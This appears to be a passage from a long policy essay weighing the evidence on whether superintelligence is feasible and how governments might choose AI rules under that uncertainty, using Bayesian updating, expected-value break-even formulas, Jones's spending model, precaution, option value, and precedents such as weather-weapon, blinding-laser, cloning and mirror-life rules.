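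Poor judgement about research may be more serious, because AI that cannot tell good ideas from bad ones would need people to direct it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

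Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). This is the clearest case of an ability that failed to improve while models set new benchmark records. But the test is small and covers only one kind of judgement, and Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, mentioned earlier, suggests the opposite. Experts may also be wrong about which proposals are good, and nobody will know until someone carries them out.

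### What researchers have predicted

Few surveys have asked experts about superintelligence directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked 170 people, including members of AI conferences and some of the field's most-cited researchers, to assume that machines could already do most jobs as well as a typical human, and to estimate how likely machines were to then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. The most-cited researchers gave lower medians of 5 and 50 per cent. The sample was small and included many people with a special interest in AGI, but even the most-cited researchers did not treat superintelligence as impossible.

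*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, they gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when Grace's team asked other participants when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Doing every task and doing every job are nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

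The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked a narrower question for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result does not rule out reaching AGI by other methods. About 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until it could be made fully safe.

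All three surveys came before the results of 2026. Two more recent forecasts from individuals are much bolder, though neither is about superintelligence. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 per cent (Digg, 2026). His colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Both know more than most academics about unreleased systems, but their company benefits when people believe them.

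Predictions about what AI could not do also have a poor record. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve some of the hardest problems in the original FrontierMath for at least several years. Within two years, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4. ARC Prize had expected that even AIs that could finish its games would need many more actions than a person. It now reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

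In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter had underestimated what a narrow machine could do, and anyone who shared his premise would have concluded from Kasparov's defeat that AGI had arrived. People who believe superintelligence is possible have made equally large mistakes. For example, I. J. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

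### How far a success should move a sceptic

Suppose a sceptic starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence is impossible. The sceptic gives a 15 per cent chance that machines will never reach the human level, and another 15 per cent that they will pass it but stop well short of superintelligence. That leaves a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible.

An AI then passes a demanding test of human-level ability. To apply Bayes's rule, the sceptic has to ask how likely this success was under each hypothesis. For illustration, put it at 10 per cent if machines can never reach the human level and 40 per cent under either of the other two. The sceptic multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives

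0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015
0.15 × 0.4 = 0.060
0.70 × 0.4 = 0.280

and then divides each result by the total, 0.355. The middle column of the table below shows the outcome. The last column shows what would happen if the AI had instead done something beyond any person, and the sceptic thought this only 20 per cent likely if machines stop somewhere above the human level.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After a human-level success | After a success beyond any person |
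|---|---|---|---|
| Machines never reach the human level | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Machines pass it but stop short of superintelligence | 15% | 17% | 9% |
| Superintelligence is possible | 70% | 79% | 86% |

After the human-level success, the total for "impossible" falls from 30 per cent to 21. The whole fall comes from the first row. The belief in a higher limit becomes slightly more likely, because the success was just as likely under that belief as under the belief that superintelligence is possible. More human-level successes could drive the first row to zero, but they could not bring the sceptic's total for "impossible" below 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent. Yoshua Bengio took a similar position before the current excitement about AI, in *Superintelligence*, a post responding to a newspaper article from January 2022. He was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves but thought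 it "far from certain" that they could build AI that was wildly smarter.

The Riemann proof belongs in the last column, at least within mathematics. How much it should change a sceptic's mind depends on what they expected of machines that stop above the human level. Someone who expects AI to excel where a computer can check the work, and to struggle elsewhere, would have thought the proof about equally likely with or without a general limit. They would replace the 20 per cent with about 40 and end up near the middle column.

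Doubts about a test also shrink the update. If the answers might have leaked, a machine that could never reach the human level would be more likely to pass. The sceptic might put that chance at 30 per cent instead of 10, and the total for "impossible" would then fall only from 30 to 27 per cent. The sceptic also cannot repeat the full update for every new record. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same set of abilities behind success at its games and the new proofs, so once one of these results is known, the others are less surprising.

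The same rule applies to things that have not happened. Landgrebe and Smith make no such calculation, but El Louadi argued in November 2025 that sixty years without recursive self-improvement required "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe. The direction is right, but the size of the update depends on how strongly people expected self-improvement by then. If superintelligence is possible but had only a 5 per cent chance of producing visible self-improvement by 2025, its absence should raise the sceptic's probability that superintelligence is impossible from 30 per cent to 31. If the chance was 50 per cent, that probability should rise to 46 per cent.

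A sceptic who believes in a limit just above the human level would learn most from AI's performance on tasks with plenty of room for improvement and no quick way to check the answer. Forecasting is one such task, so a large, lasting lead over the best human forecasters would be stronger evidence than another perfect score on a puzzle game. AI did not have such a lead by December 2026.

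## How to choose a policy without knowing whether superintelligence is possible

The evidence to December 2026 allows well-informed people to disagree widely about whether superintelligence is feasible. A government cannot put off its decision until they agree, because leaving AI unregulated in the meantime is also a decision. Economists usually compare options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10.

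### A table and a formula

The formula used earlier, *pS* + *O* − *C*, put everything a rule does about superintelligence into the single term *S*. It helps to split that term up, because people who disagree about a rule may be disagreeing about different parts of it. Let

- *p* be the chance that superintelligence is feasible,
- *L* the expected loss if someone builds it without the rule,
- *e* the share of that loss the rule prevents,
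- *G* the benefits of superintelligence that the rule delays or forgoes,
- *C* the rule's cost, whether or not superintelligence is feasible, and
- *B* its other benefits, again in either case.

| | If superintelligence is feasible | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Value of adopting the rule | *eL* − *G* + *B* − *C* | *B* − *C* |
| Value of having no rule | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the first column by *p* and the second by 1 − *p*, then adding, gives the rule's expected value. The rule pays if

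*p*(*eL* − *G*) + *B* > *C*

When *C* is larger than *B* and *eL* is larger than *G*, the rule pays only if *p* is above a break-even probability of

(*C* − *B*)/(*eL* − *G*)

*L* is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it includes any doubt about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Jerry Kaplan, who expects a superintelligence to wait for instructions, would put *L* close to zero whatever value he gave *p*.

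Suppose a rule costs $200 billion and has other benefits worth $50 billion, such as fewer computer break-ins. Without the rule, the expected loss from superintelligence is $100,000 billion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The rule would also prevent $2,000 billion of benefits. These figures are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Share of the loss prevented (*e*) | *eL* − *G*, in billions of dollars | Break-even probability |
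|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 5% |
| 3% | 1,000 | 15% |
| 2% | 0 | None: the rule never pays |

Even a sceptic who gives superintelligence a 2 per cent chance should support the rule if it prevents a tenth of the loss, but if it prevents only a fiftieth, even someone certain that superintelligence is feasible should oppose it.

A rule's effectiveness can therefore matter more than whether superintelligence is feasible. Someone certain that it is feasible would want this rule to prevent at least 2.15 per cent of the loss, while someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance would want at least 3.5 per cent. Although their estimates of *p* differ tenfold, they would disagree about the rule only if its effectiveness fell between those two figures. The threshold rises further at very low probabilities, reaching 17 per cent of the loss at a 1 per cent chance of feasibility.

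Several of the arguments described earlier are about *e*. Baroness Neville-Jones's doubt about a moratorium without the United States is one, since a ban that left out the country with the leading companies would prevent little. Sriram Krishnan's worry about competition with China is another. If a ban let a less careful developer take the lead, *e* could even be negative.

A rule whose other benefits exceed its costs is worth adopting even when *p* is zero, but it could still be a mistake if superintelligence is feasible. Suppose that the other benefits in the example were $250 billion and the rule prevented only 1 per cent of the loss. Then *eL* − *G* would be minus $1,000 billion. The rule would be worth adopting only if *p* were below 5 per cent, so sceptics should support it and believers should not.

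### How much is it worth spending?

To put a figure on *L*, someone has to decide what a life is worth. American government agencies use about $10 million when they set safety standards, so they will approve a measure that costs up to $100,000 for each person it spares a 1 per cent risk of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied that figure to the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones was struck by the American response to Covid-19, in which the country gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk.

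In Jones's model, people decide how much of their income to give up now to reduce the chance of a single catastrophe later. They should keep spending until another dollar does no more good this way than if they consumed it. That leads to the equation

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the risk of extinction. The percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent is *η*, and *v* is the value of an average person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A value of $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 per cent and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it would be worth spending nearly 1.8 per cent of income.

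Jones's main estimate is far higher. It assumes that a 1 per cent risk arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's national output would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of output, which removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This estimate does not count future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending would rise to 29.5 per cent of output a year.

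Nobody knows the values of these quantities, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. In 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent, which would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to an interview with Jones by Gilson (2026). But in 33 per cent of the runs it was zero. Because the ranges were assumed, the average is not a forecast, and the runs that gave zero are as informative as the average.

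Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. If we start from Jones's main assumptions and make the spending a fifth as effective, the best amount falls to zero. The same happens if we instead lower the assumed risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Jones's risk figure already includes the chance that dangerous AI can be built at all, so doubt about feasibility lowers it. Suppose that all the risk comes from superintelligence, and that superintelligence, if feasible, has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely to be feasible arrives at Jones's 1 per cent risk, while someone who thinks it 1 per cent likely arrives at 0.1 per cent and, under his model, should spend nothing. Jones told Gilson that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" before acting. His model supports that, but it does not support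 acting on a probability however small.

Jones also assumes that AI development will go ahead, and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Money for safety research does not delay the benefits of superintelligence, so *G* is close to zero. A ban is harder to justify because it would delay those benefits. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that relatively large risks of extinction could be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year, if it also helped people live longer.

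Putting a value on lives can weaken or strengthen the case for a rule in this illustration. At $10 million per life, the $2,000 billion of forgone benefits is equivalent to 200,000 lives. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would cost $6,000 billion, and the rule would have to prevent more than 6 per cent of the loss to be worth having. But the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 million billion, so an *L* of $100,000 billion corresponds to a chance of only one in 800 that a feasible superintelligence kills everyone. If that chance were 1 per cent, *L* would be eight times larger, and even a rule that prevented only 2 per cent of it would be worth having once *p* passed about 1.1 per cent. Weak rules fail the test only when the forgone benefits are about as large as the loss prevented.

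### Precaution

People who distrust such calculations often appeal to precaution instead. Price (2023) writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The formula already has this property. If *L* in the original example were ten times larger and the rule prevented a tenth of it, the break-even probability would fall from 1.9 per cent to about 0.15 per cent.

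Under the modest form of the precautionary principle, a lack of proof of serious danger is not a reason to do nothing. Governments endorsed a version of it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation should wait for proof that superintelligence is possible, but it does not help a government choose between a ban, compulsory testing and a larger research budget.

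A stronger form of the principle would forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes close to this, since it would prohibit development until scientists agreed that it was safe. But regulation has dangers too. A ban on superintelligence might prevent the discovery of medicines that would have saved millions of people, or push the work into a less careful country. It might also give governments powers over computing that they later abuse. Nobody can prove that these things will not happen, so a principle that forbids anything not shown to be safe would also forbid the ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*.

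A supporter of the ban can reasonably answer that delayed medicines would be a smaller disaster than human extinction. But comparing the two dangers means weighing their probabilities as well as their sizes, which is the calculation that strong precaution was supposed to replace.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking precautions specifically against catastrophic worst cases. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Second, politicians delay precautions whose burdens fall now and whose benefits come much later. Both are reasons to apply expected value properly. The third goes further, because it concerns cases in which nobody can assign probabilities.

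When the probabilities of outcomes are unknown, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that such uncertainty is real and may apply to some problems raised by AI. One possible response is the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein writes in *Averting Catastrophe* that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and face a possible catastrophe.

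Maximin works well for a measure that is certain to remove the worst case. Most AI rules would only make the worst case less likely. With such a rule in force, the worst case is that someone builds a disastrous superintelligence anyway and the country also bears the burden of the rule. That is slightly worse than a disaster without the rule, so under maximin the country should do nothing, even if the rule would have halved the chance of disaster. Anyone who finds this absurd thinks that probabilities matter, even when people know them only roughly.

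Not knowing whether superintelligence is possible is no reason for calm either. Under the heading *‘We simply do not know’*, the article on Knightian uncertainty describes how people cope with not knowing by relying on past experience or on what everyone else believes. They might reason, for example, that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none. John Maynard Keynes listed these habits in 1937 because he thought them ridiculous.

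### Waiting to learn

Delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile because some uncertainty shrinks with time. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for natural resources. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The example below uses simpler numbers than the chapter's.

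Suppose a government can either keep a forest or clear it for farmland worth 100. The forest is equally likely to be worth 160, if it contains valuable species, or 20, if it does not. Its expected value is 90, so a government that had to decide today would clear it. But suppose the government could wait a year, at a cost of 5 in lost crops, and learn the forest's value. It would keep the forest if it was worth 160, and otherwise clear it and get 95. The expected value of waiting is therefore (160 + 95)/2 = 127.5, which is 27.5 more than clearing the forest now. That extra amount is the option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

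Waiting has this value only if the government learns something that could change its decision. The OECD's chapter points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The decision must also be hard to reverse, since a government that could instantly regrow the forest would lose little by clearing it.

The argument seems to favour a ban on superintelligence, because a legislature can repeal a law but might be unable to switch off a machine that outwits everybody. But regulation can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to regulate less, or later. The OECD finds both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, where warming may be permanent and money spent on preventing it can't be recovered. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility can make environmental policies hard to undo, and that this often has a larger effect than irreversible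 environmental damage does.

Some effects of a ban on superintelligence would outlast its repeal. Companies would lose much of the money they had spent on data centres, and a new agency and its supporters would resist its abolition. Researchers would move to other fields or countries. Most seriously, repealing the ban would not help patients who had died while a cure was delayed.

If superintelligence is feasible and dangerous, building it is still harder to undo than banning it. People can repeal a bad ban to stop further harm, but after a takeover by machines, there might be nobody able to undo the decision to build. Building is also hard to undo because companies can copy a trained model and rivals can copy the method that produced it. But if superintelligence is impossible, trying to build it carries no risk of a takeover, and only the ban does irreversible harm. Option value therefore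 gives extra weight to irrecoverable losses in proportion to their probability, so the decision still depends on *p*.

The design of the rule also affects what people learn while they wait. A ban on all research on powerful AI would stop much of the work that might show whether superintelligence is feasible or controllable. After ten years of delay, the government might know little more than it did at the start. A rule that restricted the largest training runs but allowed safety research on existing models would let people learn more.

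Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology while it is still learning about the dangers. The technology grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. If *μ* is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, it changes at the rate

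d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

where 1/*λ* is the average wait for the disaster, if there is going to be one.

In their example, the probability starts at 20 per cent and the average wait is twenty years. Without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years, 3 per cent after forty and 1 per cent after sixty. A disaster would cause damage of one to five times an affected industry's output, and half the industries using the technology could not abandon it. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. The economy should take about forty years to fully adopt the new one if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost sixty if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

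In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only if a disaster would do great damage. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less compared with the risk of ruining that future. If the damage in an industry is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually.

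Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes could correct this if regulators knew enough about each industry. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen far enough would be simpler than such taxes and still better than having no rule.

This is a serious argument for going slowly with AI, but it applies less well to superintelligence, because the model is about adopting a technology that already exists. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if one could have happened, so a safe decade with weaker systems would be poor evidence that a superintelligence was safe. Gradual adoption would not help much either if a single system in one laboratory could cause the disaster. The paper acknowledges some other limits. The model assumes that people learn at the same speed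 however widely they use the technology, but in reality early use might teach them how to use it safely. Faster adoption might also be best if rules could prevent misuse directly.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A common objection to this approach is that it can justify almost anything. Some philosophers count the loss of every future generation as part of the harm of extinction, which makes *L* astronomically large. If *L* in the original example were ten billion times larger and the rule prevented a tenth of it, the rule would be worth adopting even if the chance that superintelligence was feasible were less than two in a trillion. Nobody can tell a chance that small from zero, so a government that reasoned this way would have to act on every claim of a possible catastrophe.

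Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that AI is a "normal technology", compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the possible reward is infinite. One weakness of the wager is that a different god might punish those believers. Enormous stakes can likewise justify opposite AI policies. There is a tiny chance that only a superintelligence could save humanity from an asteroid or a plague, in which case a ban would cause the extinction it was meant to prevent. With stakes this large, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, which nobody knows.

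The best reply is to stop counting such stakes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley agree that the argument from future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's model, an example of this kind of analysis, puts a finite value on life, so its optimal spending is zero once the risk is low enough.

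A second reply is that few people in the dispute think the chance of superintelligence is tiny. Estimates in the surveys described earlier were in the tens of per cent, and even acting on a sceptic's estimate of 5 per cent would not be Pascal's wager. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. The Pascal's wager objection is still useful against advocates who answer every doubt about feasibility by claiming that the stakes are even higher.

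### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that nobody knows the probabilities. They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for the risk that AI causes human extinction. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do to estimate the chance of a car accident, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of smaller impacts to estimate the danger from large asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements of this risk differ enormously.

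In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to be visible on the tournament report's graph.

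Forecasters' past success does not help to show whose estimates of very rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, but this would hardly affect their scores because such events almost never happen. With the Brier score described earlier, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

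They also argue that a state needs to justify its use of power to the people it restricts, and should not limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a company that wants to release an open model, which anyone can download and change, can fairly ask for a better reason to restrict it than a forecaster's intuition.

Much of this objection is right, and it is a strong reason to distrust any policy that depends on whether a risk is 1 or 3 per cent. But a government using the formula only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even probability. In the example where the rule prevented a tenth of the loss, people who put feasibility at 5, 30 and 90 per cent would all reach the same decision. If the break-even probability were 15 per cent, their disagreement would lead them to different decisions, and the government should then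 look for a more effective rule or better evidence.

The objection is also stronger against some parts of the formula than others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy, can be useful if the milestones are clearly defined. Whether superintelligence is feasible is partly such a question, and evidence about it arrives every few months. There is much less evidence about *L*, because nobody has seen how a superintelligence would behave, or about *e*, because nobody has tried to enforce a ban on one.

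In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that suggest better evidence about the danger may never come in time. First, if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail today, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. Second, a very convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. Third, those who could describe the most convincing route may sensibly keep it to themselves. Demanding a detailed case before acting could therefore mean never acting, even if the danger is real. However, the same reasoning would protect a false alarm from criticism, so although it explains why evidence is missing, it is not evidence that the danger is real.

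Unreliable estimates don't favour leaving AI alone either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and predict that these would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented below the essay that "uncertainty cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. A government that declines to act because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as it would if the probability were below the break-even point. The political argument has a similar gap, since people who never agreed to the risk might reasonably reject being exposed to it.

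Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a wide range of estimates of the risk and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that reducing uncertainty should be a main goal of policy and that resilience should be the general approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever causes it. For instance, a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better prepared for both an attack by criminals using AI and an ordinary power cut. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

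In the formula's terms, they are looking for policies whose other benefits *B* exceed their costs *C*. People can agree on such a policy without agreeing about *p*, as long as it does not delay or forgo much of what superintelligence might offer. That is a considerable advantage in a democracy, and a government could reasonably start with these policies. But the same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Backup systems and better-protected networks might stop most human attackers and still fail against a machine that was far better at attack than any person was at defence. If they failed, a government that had relied on resilience alone would have prevented very little of the loss.

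Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to take that chance partly because they reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. They expect the effects of AI to spread over decades and think people will be better able to prepare for later stages once they have seen the earlier ones. If they are right about the speed, a government can begin with resilience and add stricter rules when it needs them. But it may not have time to pass those rules if AI sharply speeds up AI research.

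## Earlier rules for technologies that did not exist

A government could avoid a last-minute rush by making its rules before anyone builds a superintelligence. Governments and scientists have made rules for several technologies that nobody had built, or that had barely left the laboratory, although Kaplan's slogan, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," suggests that early rules would be futile. In at least one other case, experts decided that a rule was unnecessary.

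### Weather weapons and blinding lasers

Between 1967 and 1972, the United States flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia, hoping that heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Nobody could prove how much extra rain fell, because nobody knew how much would have fallen anyway. More ambitious ideas, such as steering hurricanes or setting off earthquakes, were speculation.

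The *Environmental Modification Convention* (1977) took effect in October 1978. It bars parties from harming one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. The preamble refers only to scientific advances that "may open new possibilities". Because the rule depends on effects, it would cover a method that nobody had imagined in 1977.

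The convention has had almost no downside, since it leaves peaceful uses alone and several countries still seed clouds to bring rain or snow. No party has ever made a formal complaint under it, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody has learned to steer a hurricane.

Blinding lasers were much closer to use when states banned them. Armies already had lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, several had worked on lasers to use against people, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers would be lawful. A conference in Vienna adopted the ban in October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The ban forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it exempts blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally.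 The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol has no inspections or sanctions and does not prevent anyone from developing or stockpiling the weapons.

Armies therefore gave up little. No country seems to have used blinding weapons on a large scale since, though commanders have limited need for them when they can shoot the enemy instead.

### Cloning laws that expected a different method

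In 1990 Germany made it a crime to create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another person. A British law passed the same year banned replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, which then seemed the most likely way to clone someone. Nobody had yet cloned an adult mammal. Researchers in Scotland did so in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. One of 277 such eggs produced a live lamb, Dolly.

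Neither law quite fitted this method. The British law covered replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but not replacing the nucleus of an egg. German lawyers debated whether a clone would have "the same" genetic information, since a small part of its DNA comes from the egg. In November 2001 an English court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the British law, because that law defined embryos by fertilisation. Within three weeks, Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later disagreed with the ruling.

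The new British law still let scientists clone embryos for stem-cell research, while Germany's did not, so how much research a cloning ban blocked depended on which step it prohibited. Countries at the United Nations could not agree on which step to prohibit. In 2005 they settled for a declaration against human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity", a phrase that each government could interpret as it liked.

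Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, which makes human cloning look feasible. Yet nobody has produced a verified human clone. The laws may be part of the reason, but so is the high failure rate of cloning, which would make any attempt dangerous for the mother and child.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed building blocks and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and everything would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

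In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such an organism, argued that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply almost unopposed in people, animals and plants.
2. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it.
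3. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common enough in nature and inside the body.
4. It might therefore spread like an invasive species, and nobody could treat entire ecosystems.

They thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper (Glickstein et al., November 2026), still describes it as hypothetical, and RAND puts it 10 to 30 years away.

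Adamala and colleagues recommend that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders not support it. They would also bar anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins. They want no new limits on most other work with mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make those molecules without mirror bacteria, so the scientists think a ban would give up few benefits.

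Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, objected in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that acting so early was "like banning the transistor" for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. He also expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. The transistor comparison is poor in one respect, because banning transistors would have stopped all of modern computing, whereas this proposal spares most of the useful research. But Ellington also worried that governments would restrict more research than the scientists intended, which could happen. Adamala defended the early warning by saying she could list the remaining steps, none of which relied on a breakthrough that might never come.

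The response has been quick but mostly voluntary. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have refused to support attempts to create mirror life and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation have since jointly declared that mirror organisms should never be created (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). No group is known to be trying to make one, but the technology is so far off that this would probably be true even without the warning.

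Scientists now disagree mainly about the intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs cheaper to produce but would also bring scientists closer to building a mirror bacterium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that a laboratory could check whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, and the experiments he proposes would not bring anyone closer to building one. Nobody has a test for the danger of superintelligence that so clearly avoids bringing it closer.

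### Judging what is too remote

Twenty years before the warning about mirror life, experts considered another kind of artificial self-replicator and decided against special rules. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had warned that tiny self-copying machines might run out of control and reduce the living world to "grey goo". Many participants at a British workshop thought such machines were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Drexler still thought they were possible, but he argued in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that factories without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator.

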